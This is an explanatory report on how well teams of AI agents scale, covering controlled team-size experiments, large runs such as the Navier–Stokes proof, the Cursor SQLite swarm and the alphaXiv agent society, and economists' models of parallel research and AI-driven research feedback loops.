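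The Qwen teams benefited from variation in their scores, but extra runs added little for GPT-5.6 Sol on the graph task, where one agent averaged 83.0 and the best of five averaged 84.6. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents all worked alone, however, and the comparison doesn't show which side would score higher if five of them worked as a team, as the Qwen agents did. On one of the graphics-processor tasks, a single GPT-5.6 Sol run scored 20.2, and the best of ten Qwen teams averaged 16.5.

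Weak copies did worse when their work had to fit together into one program. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave all 200 ProgramBench tasks to teams in which a lead agent delegates work to others. They used three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the strongest; Terra, in the middle; and Luna, the cheapest. A Terra lead with Luna workers scored 10.3 per cent lower than a single Sol agent. A Sol lead with Luna workers writing the code also did worse than Sol alone, and cost more.

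Luna workers were good value when they only planned and explored. Before the lead wrote any code, they ran the original program on many inputs and reported how it behaved. Using Luna instead of Sol for this work gave 47.5 per cent of the improvement that an all-Sol team brought, for 13.9 per cent of the extra cost. With 16 Luna workers in this role, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70 per cent less.

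The effect of adding workers also depended on their job. Two Luna planners raised the score by 3.2 per cent over a single Sol agent, and 16 raised it by 7.1 per cent. Workers that wrote or tested code stopped helping once there were four of them. Samway and colleagues found that extra planners kept discovering new things about the original program, while extra coders split the work into more files for the lead to combine. On a smaller set of tasks that supplied the program's layout in advance, however, workers helped most by writing code.

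In experiments by Samway and colleagues, all-Sol teams beat a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much, and most took longer. This shows that a team can do better than one attempt. But the budgets were not equal, so several independent attempts, or one longer attempt, might have done as well for the same money.

### Managers and flat teams

The teams of ten discussed so far were all flat. Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which one agent assigned work to nine others, who could not communicate with each other. On the three tasks they report, these managed teams did worse than both flat teams and independent agents at every budget. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and learned of each other's discoveries only if the manager passed them on.

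An agent in a flat team can also start to manage the others. Wang and colleagues looked for this in 707 runs and found only five in which one agent gave most of the instructions throughout. In one of these, an agent took charge minutes after a teammate found a promising answer. It divided up the search and told the others which directions to avoid. Later, it kept the teammate that had found the answer mostly waiting for about 50 minutes. The team finished fourth of the ten teams of that size.

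Anthropic's highest reported score on BrowseComp, 88.5 per cent, came from a team whose manager could only delegate to other agents and wait for their answers. The team of five, whose members could message each other, scored 85.4 per cent. But the manager had no overall token limit, so the managed team may have scored higher because it used more tokens. Searching for facts also suits a manager better than improving code does, because one agent can check a date without knowing what the others have found.

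Managers also make mistakes. When Samway and colleagues let the lead keep working while its workers ran, it often acted on partial results or finished the task before the workers had reported. This lowered scores by about six points, and explicitly telling the lead to collect every report first eliminated the loss. Letting the agents message each other during the work didn't improve results, and it lowered the scores of all-Luna teams by 4.4 to 7.1 points. In most of the messages, workers reported to a lead that would have received their results anyway.

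A single manager has limited capacity to coordinate a very large team, but flat teams can develop some structure of their own. In Zhan and colleagues' run with 1,024 agents, several agents specialised in merging other agents' code. An agent with finished work could contact a few of them, hand the work to the first that replied and cancel the other requests. No single agent had to keep track of the whole project, and when one agent failed at a technical problem, another with experience in that area could take over.

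### From a hundred agents to a million

Wang and colleagues ran teams of up to 100 agents, and Zhan and colleagues ran teams of up to about 1,000, so neither came close to testing a million. The results are a better guide to organising a million copies than to predicting how well they would do. They favour many separate small teams over one huge team when only the best solution counts, and a larger team when the work splits into many parts.

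A larger budget favours teams of ten if their scores vary as much as single agents' scores do. With a million agents, the teams' average would need to be only about 0.5 standard deviations above the single agents' average for the best team to match the best single agent, compared with 0.97 with 100 agents. But the teams' scores varied less on eight of the 12 tasks, and a smaller spread matters more as the number of attempts grows. On a task about speeding up an image-recognition program, the formula gives teams of ten a lead of 13 per cent with 100 agents and only 3 per cent with a million. On the graph task, it predicts an impossible score of 116 for the teams, since the scale stops at 100.

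Extrapolating from the large software team is even more speculative, because the gains from adding agents were already shrinking and a program has a limited number of parts to divide among them. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 points to the pandoc score up to 128 agents, but only about 1.4 points from 128 to 1,024. If every further doubling also added 1.4 points, a million agents would pass about 69 per cent of the tests.

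Communication would also have to change. In Zhan and colleagues' system, each agent's shared findings go to every other agent. If 1,024 agents each share one finding, the system makes about a million deliveries. With a million agents, it would make a trillion, and each agent would have a million findings to read. Managers could filter the findings, but if each had ten subordinates, a million workers would need six layers of management and 111,111 managers. If each layer passed on 90 per cent of what mattered, only 53 per cent would reach the top.

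Groups that mostly work apart might avoid some of this. Studies of human groups cited by Wang and colleagues found that dense communication spreads good solutions quickly but ends exploration early, and that dividing an organisation into separate subgroups preserves variety. A million copies could work as 100,000 teams of ten that exchange their best results once a day. None of the experiments in this section tested such an arrangement, and the best team size might be larger than ten, since larger budgets favoured larger teams on the tasks where the best size changed with the budget.

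The cost explains why nobody has tried running a million agents. At Wang and colleagues' prices, a million Qwen agents would cost about $18 million for 12 hours, and running them all at once would take roughly 400,000 processors. A cheaper test would run 1,000 agents in several arrangements on the same tasks, many times each.

Better training could make large teams more useful than these results suggest. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He described OpenAI's newer training, in which models work together, as very difficult. If models learn to ignore useless messages and keep pursuing different ideas, teams may keep improving well beyond ten agents.

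## Large runs in mathematics and science

In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem, and they solved it. That was roughly ten times as many agents as in the largest controlled experiment on team size. Other companies and research groups have published results from runs with hundreds or thousands of agents. Almost all of these runs happened once, with no smaller run for comparison, and companies are more likely to publicise runs that succeed.

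### How 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a flow can break down. The agents constructed a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up without limit, even though the outside force on the fluid is smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite. A computer has checked every step of the proof.

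The run began in early September, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. The researchers used an unreleased model that was still in training, and gave it all the open Millennium problems and a few other hard ones. They divided the agents into groups of different sizes, and each agent could message the others in its group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down. Covering both possibilities takes only two groups, so it does little to explain why the run needed 10,000 agents.

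The first success came on a related problem involving the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that solutions of these equations can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof to work from. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when one became available during the run.

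OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later passed ideas between them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to pull together the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Metz quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared the researchers to a bumble bee carrying information between groups. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents and had received some of these prompts. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

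While solving the problem, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents worked throughout, each wrote 13 million tokens, at about 41 a second, and sent a message roughly every 20 minutes. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for each message, so they seem to have worked mostly alone.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that.

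### Would fewer agents have been enough?

One agent writing 41 tokens a second would need 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. It might need fewer tokens, because a team does some of its work twice. In *Noam Brown*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Brown explained that a team is less efficient than a single agent because no member has all the context. Companies use teams anyway because they don't want to wait three years for an answer. Brown also said there is not yet very good science on teams of this size.

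In the same interview, Brown gave the model most of the credit and the multi-agent method less than a tenth. Such a share is hard to interpret when a result depends on both a model and a team, because removing either might lose the whole result. Understanding AI suggests Brown may have meant that a single copy would probably have found the proof eventually. On that reading, the team contributed speed, but if the alternative is to wait for decades, that speed determines whether anyone now alive sees the proof. The practical comparison is with a smaller team. If each agent were as productive in a smaller team, 1,000 agents would have needed about 37 days, and OpenAI could easily have waited that long.

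Brown's forecasts are consistent with both explanations. In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese account of the interview, 许 reports that Brown had expected a Millennium problem to be solved in about 2028. He based this on how long human mathematicians need for the hardest tasks that models can do, which had grown about tenfold each year, from five seconds for school problems to 100 minutes for olympiad problems. The proof came two years earlier than he expected. The new model may have been better than the trend implied. However, Patel pointed out that using much more computing power on a problem can give an early look at what later models will do with less, and running 10,000 agents is one way to use more.

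A single success is also weak evidence about how many agents the problem needed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agents searched independently and each had the same small chance of finding the proof. One success in one run is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with the whole group having had only a 5 per cent chance, in which case 1,000 agents would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance. It is also consistent with the group having been so large that it was almost certain to succeed, in which case 1,000 agents might have been almost certain to succeed too.

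OpenAI also concentrated on Navier–Stokes because the Euler result made it look the most promising of several problems, so the success partly reflects selecting the best of several attempts. OpenAI announced no solution to the other Millennium problems, but this is only weak evidence against large teams, because it had moved agents away from those problems.

The Euler proof is better evidence that a much smaller team can do exceptional work. It took about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI had chosen Euler as one of several easier problems, so the proof doesn't show that 100 agents could have solved Navier–Stokes.

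Two mathematicians came close with apparently far less computing power. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released three papers written with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic but did this in his spare time. They had used several companies' models to solve three closely related problems, including a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* quotes Buckmaster as saying that what mattered was that a mathematician and a language model could now do all this work in a month.

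Their work isn't a test of a single copy either, because two experts steered it. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster said progress had been slow for most of the previous year. But their work makes it less plausible that the field was stuck until someone could run 10,000 agents.

Both efforts also built on a published idea by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or layers, into a new solution that breaks down. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was no longer smooth, so their result didn't meet the terms of the prize. The remaining task was to keep the combined force smooth. Bubeck told reporters that the agents' Euler proof used completely different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs.

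Completing a strategy from the literature is like the multi-stage tasks in which teams do well in theory, and OpenAI's procedure, in which separate groups received each other's best insights, suits such a task. A large number of agents would have been essential if the problem had instead needed a strategy that the model produces once in a million attempts. Nobody can tell from one run whether the large group, the exchange of insights or the upgraded model made the difference.

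A fair repeat is now difficult. The proof is on the internet and will enter the training data of future models, so OpenAI would need to use the September model and a copy of the web from before the announcement.

### Four thousand problems with little effort on each

A month later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

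The manuscripts are consistent with Brown's view that the model deserves most of the credit, because nobody organised thousands of agents around each problem or carried ideas between groups. They don't prove that one copy did each piece of work, since a single prompt can start more than one copy. The solved problems were presumably among the easier ones in the set, and few are as hard as Navier–Stokes.

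The Xena Project (2026) reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45 per cent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. Readers have to find mistakes in the rest in other ways. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error.

Anyone with 10,000 copies has to choose between these two ways of using them. The 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have given each of the 4,000 problems about 32 million, two and a half times what one Navier–Stokes agent wrote. Spreading the copies across many problems is likely to produce more results, because it includes all the problems that are easy for the model, but it is less useful to someone who needs the answer to one particular problem.

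### One gene for each agent

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research reported a run on a task that splits naturally into separate pieces. PerturbAI had disrupted genes in the brains of mice and recorded the effects in about 8 million cells. Each agent took one genetic change, studied how the cells responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation, according to *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* in Tom's Guide. The agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for the life sciences. The researchers then combined the reports into what they call a reasoning atlas.

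Nearly 2,000 agents finished the work in 32 minutes, according to *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. PerturbAI estimates that people doing the same work one step at a time would take months to a year, though the site notes that this figure did not come from a test.

The researchers compared the distributed agents with a single agent by having biologists read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had produced which. IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) reports that the biologists preferred the distributed agents' report in 75 per cent of judgements and the single agent's in 16.7 per cent, with ties in the rest. Even if each pair counts as only one judgement, a lead of about 15 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance.

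The biologists judged how convincing and useful the reports were, but they couldn't know whether the explanations were true. The budgets also seem to have been very unequal. On the largest workload, the distributed agents cited more than 700 references and the single agent cited 11, so the single agent probably did far less work. The result is good evidence that many agents do better than one agent attempting the whole job once, but it doesn't show that they would do better if both had the same budget.

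A fairer comparison would be with one agent that studied the genes one at a time, saving each report and starting the next with an empty context. At 32 minutes per gene, it would need about 44 days for 2,000 genes. There is no obvious reason its reports would be worse, because none of the agents needed another's result to study its own gene. Using many copies therefore mainly saved time here, and dividing the work into small questions may account for most of the improvement in the reports.

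Combining the reports can reveal things that no single report contains. In some neurons of the cerebellum, disrupting the gene Tsc2 changed the activity of many genes involved in communication between neurons. Disrupting Tsc1 did not have the same effect, even though the two genes work together to control cell growth. Another lead is a possible link between DCTN1, a gene associated with a rare disease similar to Parkinson's, and the way neurons handle cholesterol. Scientists still have to test both leads in the laboratory.

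### Two ways to organise a software swarm

Software is harder to divide than a list of genes, because the pieces have to work together. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the coding company Cursor compared an old and a new design for swarms of hundreds of agents, using the same models and the same amount of time. The task was to write a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the internet and did not know about the tests Cursor would use to grade them.

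Cursor's swarms have planners, which split up the work, and workers, which carry it out. In one comparison, copies of Grok 4.5 did both jobs.

| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Paused before two hours | 80% of tests passed in four hours |
| Changes saved in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
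| Separate packages of code | 54 | 9 |

Agents in the old swarm were busy but spent much of their effort undoing or repeating one another's work. More than 1,100 of them changed the same file, and the swarm built three separate packages for SQL, the language for querying the database.

To address these problems, the new design requires planners to make the design decisions themselves and forbids them to leave the same decision to two groups of workers. Agents record decisions in shared documents. When two changes conflict, a neutral agent resolves the conflict, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. If a file becomes too large, a worker can flag it, and another agent splits it up.

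Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarms passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests, and the old ones between 11 and 77 per cent. Every new swarm later passed them all. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner and a cheaper model as the worker, the old swarm also eventually passed every test, but it used 64,305 lines of code for the main part of the program, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

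This is one of the few large runs with a real comparison, and it is strong evidence that organisation can matter more than the number of agents or how much they write. Cursor changed many things at once, so it isn't clear which change helped most. SQLite's code is public, so the models had probably seen it during training, and a swarm might do worse on an unfamiliar program.

Cursor made no formal comparison between the swarm and a single agent, so the experiment is not evidence that a swarm does better. Lin suspects that the swarm works well more because each agent's context stays small than because the agents work in parallel. A planner never has to read the details of the code, and a worker can focus entirely on one piece. If Lin is right, a single copy could get much of the benefit by playing each role in turn with a fresh context, though it would take much longer.

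A good plan also reduced the cost of the copies. The swarm that used GPT-5.5 for every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. The swarm with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker produced work of similar quality for $1,339, including $411 for the workers. In experiments by Samway and colleagues, however, cheap workers that wrote code made a strong lead agent's results worse. Cursor's planners may have given more explicit instructions, or Composer may be better at following instructions than the cheap model in the other study.

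### A society of 936 research agents

Proofs and programs have tests that can reject bad work. In most research, people also have to decide which questions are worth answering. Over 12 weeks between August and November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. People chose the models, budgets and broad themes. According to Times Higher Education, the agents chose their own hypotheses, designs and analyses, and produced 936 studies, mostly about AI itself.

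Each agent typically led one study from start to finish. The agents exchanged about 9,500 messages, in which they criticised one another's work and shared code, but this was only about ten messages per agent in 12 weeks. The society was therefore closer to many individual researchers than to one team. The agents were not all copies of one model, because each laboratory chose its own.

The study's organisers found that 89 per cent of the recent human papers they examined introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20 per cent of the agents' papers. The agents covered a similar range of topics, but without human direction they tended to study small, freely available models and minor variations on existing tests.

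Two AI judges also scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human papers in a blind review. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of ten.

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

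The high scores for rigour deserve little trust. Reviewers checked some important criticisms by rerunning the code and comparing the results with the data. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that these checks overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The error rate among all the papers may be much lower, since these cases had drawn serious criticisms. But Times Higher Education reports that reviews of the text alone often missed errors in the code, and an AI judge may reward a paper for sounding careful.

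People were more than four times as likely as the agents to introduce something new, yet their average novelty score was only 0.4 points higher. Either the judges gave the agents credit for small variations, or many of the new concepts in the human papers were not very impressive.

Part of the gap may come from which results get written up. Human researchers who find nothing new often don't write a paper, but almost every agent produced one, and the agents reported negative findings as often as positive ones. Comparing all the agents' work with only the work people thought worth publishing makes the agents look less original than they are. The laboratories' spending limits may also have pushed agents towards small models and small experiments. These explanations probably don't account for the whole gap, because the agents were free to choose their hypotheses and repeatedly chose familiar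 ones.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, reaches a similar view from other evidence. It cites work in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. It also describes a test in which experts carried out research ideas written by a model and by people. The model's ideas had looked more novel on paper, but that advantage disappeared once the ideas were carried out, and reviewers rated the finished projects based on human ideas higher. The models in that test were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

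Large numbers can partly make up for a low rate of new ideas. If the 20 per cent figure holds for all 936 studies, about 187 of them introduced something new, as many as one would expect in 210 human papers. At the same rate, a million agents writing one paper each would produce 200,000 papers that introduced something new, although many would probably share the same idea. Someone would have to find the valuable ones, and people already had to sort through the 936 papers to decide which results deserved attention.

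The organisers did not run a second society in which the agents could not communicate, so it is unclear whether being part of a group improved any agent's research. The best evidence that it did comes from a journal that one laboratory set up in the final week, with agents as editors and reviewers. Its reviewers ran the code behind each paper and found mistakes that reading alone had not revealed. But an agent working alone could also have checked its own code this way before publishing.

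*A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes a larger society, Research City, in which about ten thousand agents have done research so far. Groups of agents propose projects, a panel scores the proposals, and the best receive computing time. A few tens of about 150 proposals became projects, and no human intervened between each call for proposals and the first results. The designers think competing groups will find better questions than one central planner would. They have proposed an experiment to test this but have not yet run it.

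Research City has already shown that separate copies can usefully check each other's results. The society was studying how to build a large model from a smaller trained one. Several groups that had never exchanged a message tested the same claim about this method, and they did not all reach the same answer. A single group might have published its answer as settled. The society has instead recorded the disagreement and invited new proposals to resolve it.

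## Estimates of what more parallel researchers add

Most of the experiments so far gave agents a single task, such as a game, a program or a set of questions. A research programme can last for decades, and each discovery changes what is worth trying next. Nobody has run a million AI researchers for years, but the number of human researchers has grown greatly over the past century. Economists have built models of how much faster knowledge grows when more people do research, and forecasters now apply these models to copies of AI systems.

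### The parallelisation exponent

A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can at least double its output by doing the same things twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams might do the same work, and that a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing because everyone can use the first.

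Economists describe this with an idea production function. In a version that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s,

growth rate of technology = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology so far, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances. The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how well researchers can work at the same time. Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, whom Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* quotes, notes that economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. When λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. When it is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

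The table applies this to a million copies of a model, all starting from the same level of technology. The last row assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the number of copies adds as much to the rate as the first copy did.

| Returns to more copies | Rate compared with one copy | Time for work that would take one copy 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 1,000,000 times | 9 hours |
| λ = 0.7 | 16,000 times | 23 days |
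| λ = 0.5 | 1,000 times | 1 year |
| Logarithmic | 21 times | 48 years |

Even at λ = 0.5, a million copies could do in one year the work that would take a single copy 1,000 years, which is too long to be practical. But they would use a million copy-years to do it, so the work would cost a thousand times as much as if one copy did it alone.

λ is hard to measure in human research because a slowdown can come from researchers duplicating each other's work or from ideas becoming harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That record fits a λ of 1, which would mean each improvement has become 18 times harder, but it also fits a λ of 0.5, which would mean each has become only about four times harder and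 duplication explains the rest.

### Estimates for AI teams

Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which he considers very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. Users can run such teams through a setting called ultra, in which, according to OpenAI, several agents work in parallel to finish complex tasks faster. If k agents finish a job S times as fast as one agent, then

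λ = ln S / ln k

In Ord's range, ten agents would finish 3.2 to 5 times as fast as one and cost 2 to 3.2 times as much in total.

The speed-ups in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 give rough estimates of λ. The estimate is 0.68 for hard web searches, where five agents were three times as fast as one; 0.54 for rewriting programs, where three agents were 1.8 times as fast; zero for easy searches, which were no faster; and about 1 for the whole search test, which was five times as fast. So λ depends heavily on the task, and a value from three or five agents is a poor guide to the value for a million.

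Understanding AI says λ may rise as companies get better at training agents to work together. It also notes that agents doing AI research can often check their progress along the way, as they could in the tasks where Park and colleagues' teams did well. Research teams might therefore do better than Ord's range suggests.

### The models behind the optimistic forecasts

Forecasters care about λ mainly because of a possible feedback loop. AIs doing research improve the software that runs AI, better software lets the same hardware run more of these researchers, and they improve the software again. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the loop speeds up only if the number of researchers grows fast enough to more than make up for the added difficulty.

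If the number of copies grows in proportion to the efficiency of the software, doubling the efficiency also doubles the number of copies. Under the formula, the additional copies multiply the rate of progress by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of further improvements divides it by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so the doublings come faster and faster when λ is larger than β.

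Naam describes two models of this loop. In Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's illustrative model for the research organisation Forethought, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. λ is then 1.38, so a million researchers would make progress about 190 million times as fast as one.

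A value above 1 means that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. This is possible, since specialists can complement one another, and in Park and colleagues' games a team of five did as well as 33 independent agents. "Effective" labour may include better researchers as well as more of them. But 2.6 looks very high as an estimate of what identical copies add, and nobody has measured anything like it in a large team.

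A high λ has less influence on whether the loop speeds up than it might seem, because forecasters usually fit their models to history. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms have improved at a steady rate 1.5 times the growth rate of the research effort behind them. Under the formula, β must then equal the human researchers' λ divided by 1.5. If that λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and assuming a higher λ makes β higher too.

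The important comparison is therefore between AI copies and the human researchers who produced the historical record. In this example, if AI copies also have a λ of 0.6, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If the first took a year, the formula would give infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, so some other limit would have to intervene. If the copies' λ is only 0.3, each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last. Ord's finding that AI teams resemble human ones would thus not undermine the historical argument for a speed-up, provided the history does show algorithms improving faster than research effort grew.

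Naam doubts that it does. He tentatively calculates that the software feedback loop is a fifth to a tenth as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

### Naam's case for very low returns

In an argument about parallel agents, Naam first distinguishes three kinds of diminishing returns. With power-law returns, output grows as the input raised to a fixed power. To double the output, the input must quadruple if the power is 0.5, rise 32-fold if it is 0.2, and rise about a thousandfold if it is 0.1. Logarithmic returns are worse, because each tenfold increase in input adds only a fixed amount of output. With sub-logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and output may stop growing.

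He then argues that the clearest evidence on larger teams shows logarithmic or sub-logarithmic gains on hard problems. If that pattern held for a billion agents, they would achieve far less than the optimistic models assume. On the table's logarithmic curve, a billion copies would work 31 times as fast as one, compared with 32,000 times at λ = 0.5 and a billion times at λ = 1.

The next step is sound. Logarithmic returns cannot sustain the feedback loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. On the same logarithmic curve, going from one million copies to two million raises the rate of progress by only 5 per cent. If the next doubling of efficiency requires 32 per cent more research, as it does when β is 0.4, it takes 26 per cent longer than the last, and later doublings take longer still.

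The weak step is treating benchmark scores as a measure of intelligence and then extrapolating the curves far beyond the data. The growth models require a team's rate of progress as an input, but the curves from team experiments mostly show how high a team scores by a deadline, and the two can behave very differently.

Suppose a single agent gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in working time, and that teams have a λ of 0.5. A hundred agents then do as much work in an hour as one agent does in ten hours, so they score 10 points more than one agent would in that hour. Ten thousand agents do 100 hours' work and score 20 points more. The scores rise logarithmically with the number of agents, even though λ stays at 0.5. Ord's estimate and Naam's curves could therefore describe the same agents.

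To tell the difference, researchers would have to measure how long a small team needs to match a large one. The tests of Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned earlier were of this kind, and teams of 10 and 30 agents caught up with a team of 100 when they had more time. If 10 agents needed three times as long as 100, for example, λ between those sizes would be about 0.48.

Extrapolating from 100 agents to a billion also multiplies the team by ten million, and experiments have given conflicting results at much smaller sizes. Wang and colleagues saw scores fall between 64 and 100 agents, while Zhan and colleagues saw them rise with teams of up to 1,024. On a test with a maximum score, the curve will always flatten eventually, however good the team is.

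A narrower version of Naam's argument still holds. If a single agent stops making progress on a hard problem however long it works, a team that only does the same work faster will just get stuck sooner. Naam thinks that a self-sustaining loop probably requires new concepts, and that parallel agents are much better at searching through variations of existing methods than at finding new concepts.

Research on human teams gives this some support. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that it opened a new direction. Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. The study was observational,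 and small and large teams may choose different problems. A million copies could also work as many small teams. But λ describes only total progress, so it can miss a change in the kind of progress.

The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, was unsure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving so quickly, with or without large teams.

### Work that has to wait

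Some limits on parallel research come from the order of the work. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the greatest possible speed-up when a share s of a job can't be divided:

speed-up with n workers = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If only 1 per cent of the work has to happen in sequence, 100 copies are 50 times as fast as one, 10,000 are 99 times as fast, and a million are just under 100 times as fast, which is the limit for any number of copies. Ten copies would be 9.2 times as fast as one, which gives a λ of 0.96, so someone who tested only small teams would think the work divided almost perfectly. Extrapolating from small teams can therefore overstate what large teams add, as well as understate it.

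For many programmers, their own judgement is the part of the work that can't be divided. Dr. Web's *Parallele KI-Agenten* describes Google developer Addy Osmani's argument that people can start any number of agents but still have to check and combine the results one at a time. Osmani advises programmers to run only as many agents as they can properly review, usually a low single-digit number. If AI systems become good enough to do the reviewing, this limit will go away, but experiments will still take time.

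Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds. AI research has the same problem, since parts of a training run depend on earlier parts. If each experiment takes a month and the copies need its result to design the next, they can complete 12 rounds a year whether there are ten of them or a million. More processors let them run more experiments in each round, while faster processors or better methods can shorten the rounds.

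They can't avoid the rounds by trying every possible version of a model at once. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Trammell calculates that storing them all on today's devices would require a structure far wider than the distance light could have travelled since the universe began.

He therefore proposes adding a ceiling on useful research effort to the standard models, which assume that enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. In his version, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing, coordinating and combining it. If the ceiling rises as fast as the effort, the standard forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than the effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly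 still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell thinks the limit on what more parallel researchers can add may be much higher for AIs than for people. New copies don't need years of education, and they can start with the same context and share code and experimental records. But they also share biases. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training could eventually make a group of AI systems more varied than a human team.

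Experiments also need computing power, and so do the copies that design them. If a million copies share 100,000 processors for their experiments, each has a tenth of a processor. Naam's earlier work on OpenAI suggests that such shortages may already matter. OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only 60 per cent. If tokens measured research labour and experiments measured progress, λ would be about 0.1. Both measures are rough, because agents may spend tokens on choosing better experiments instead of running more.

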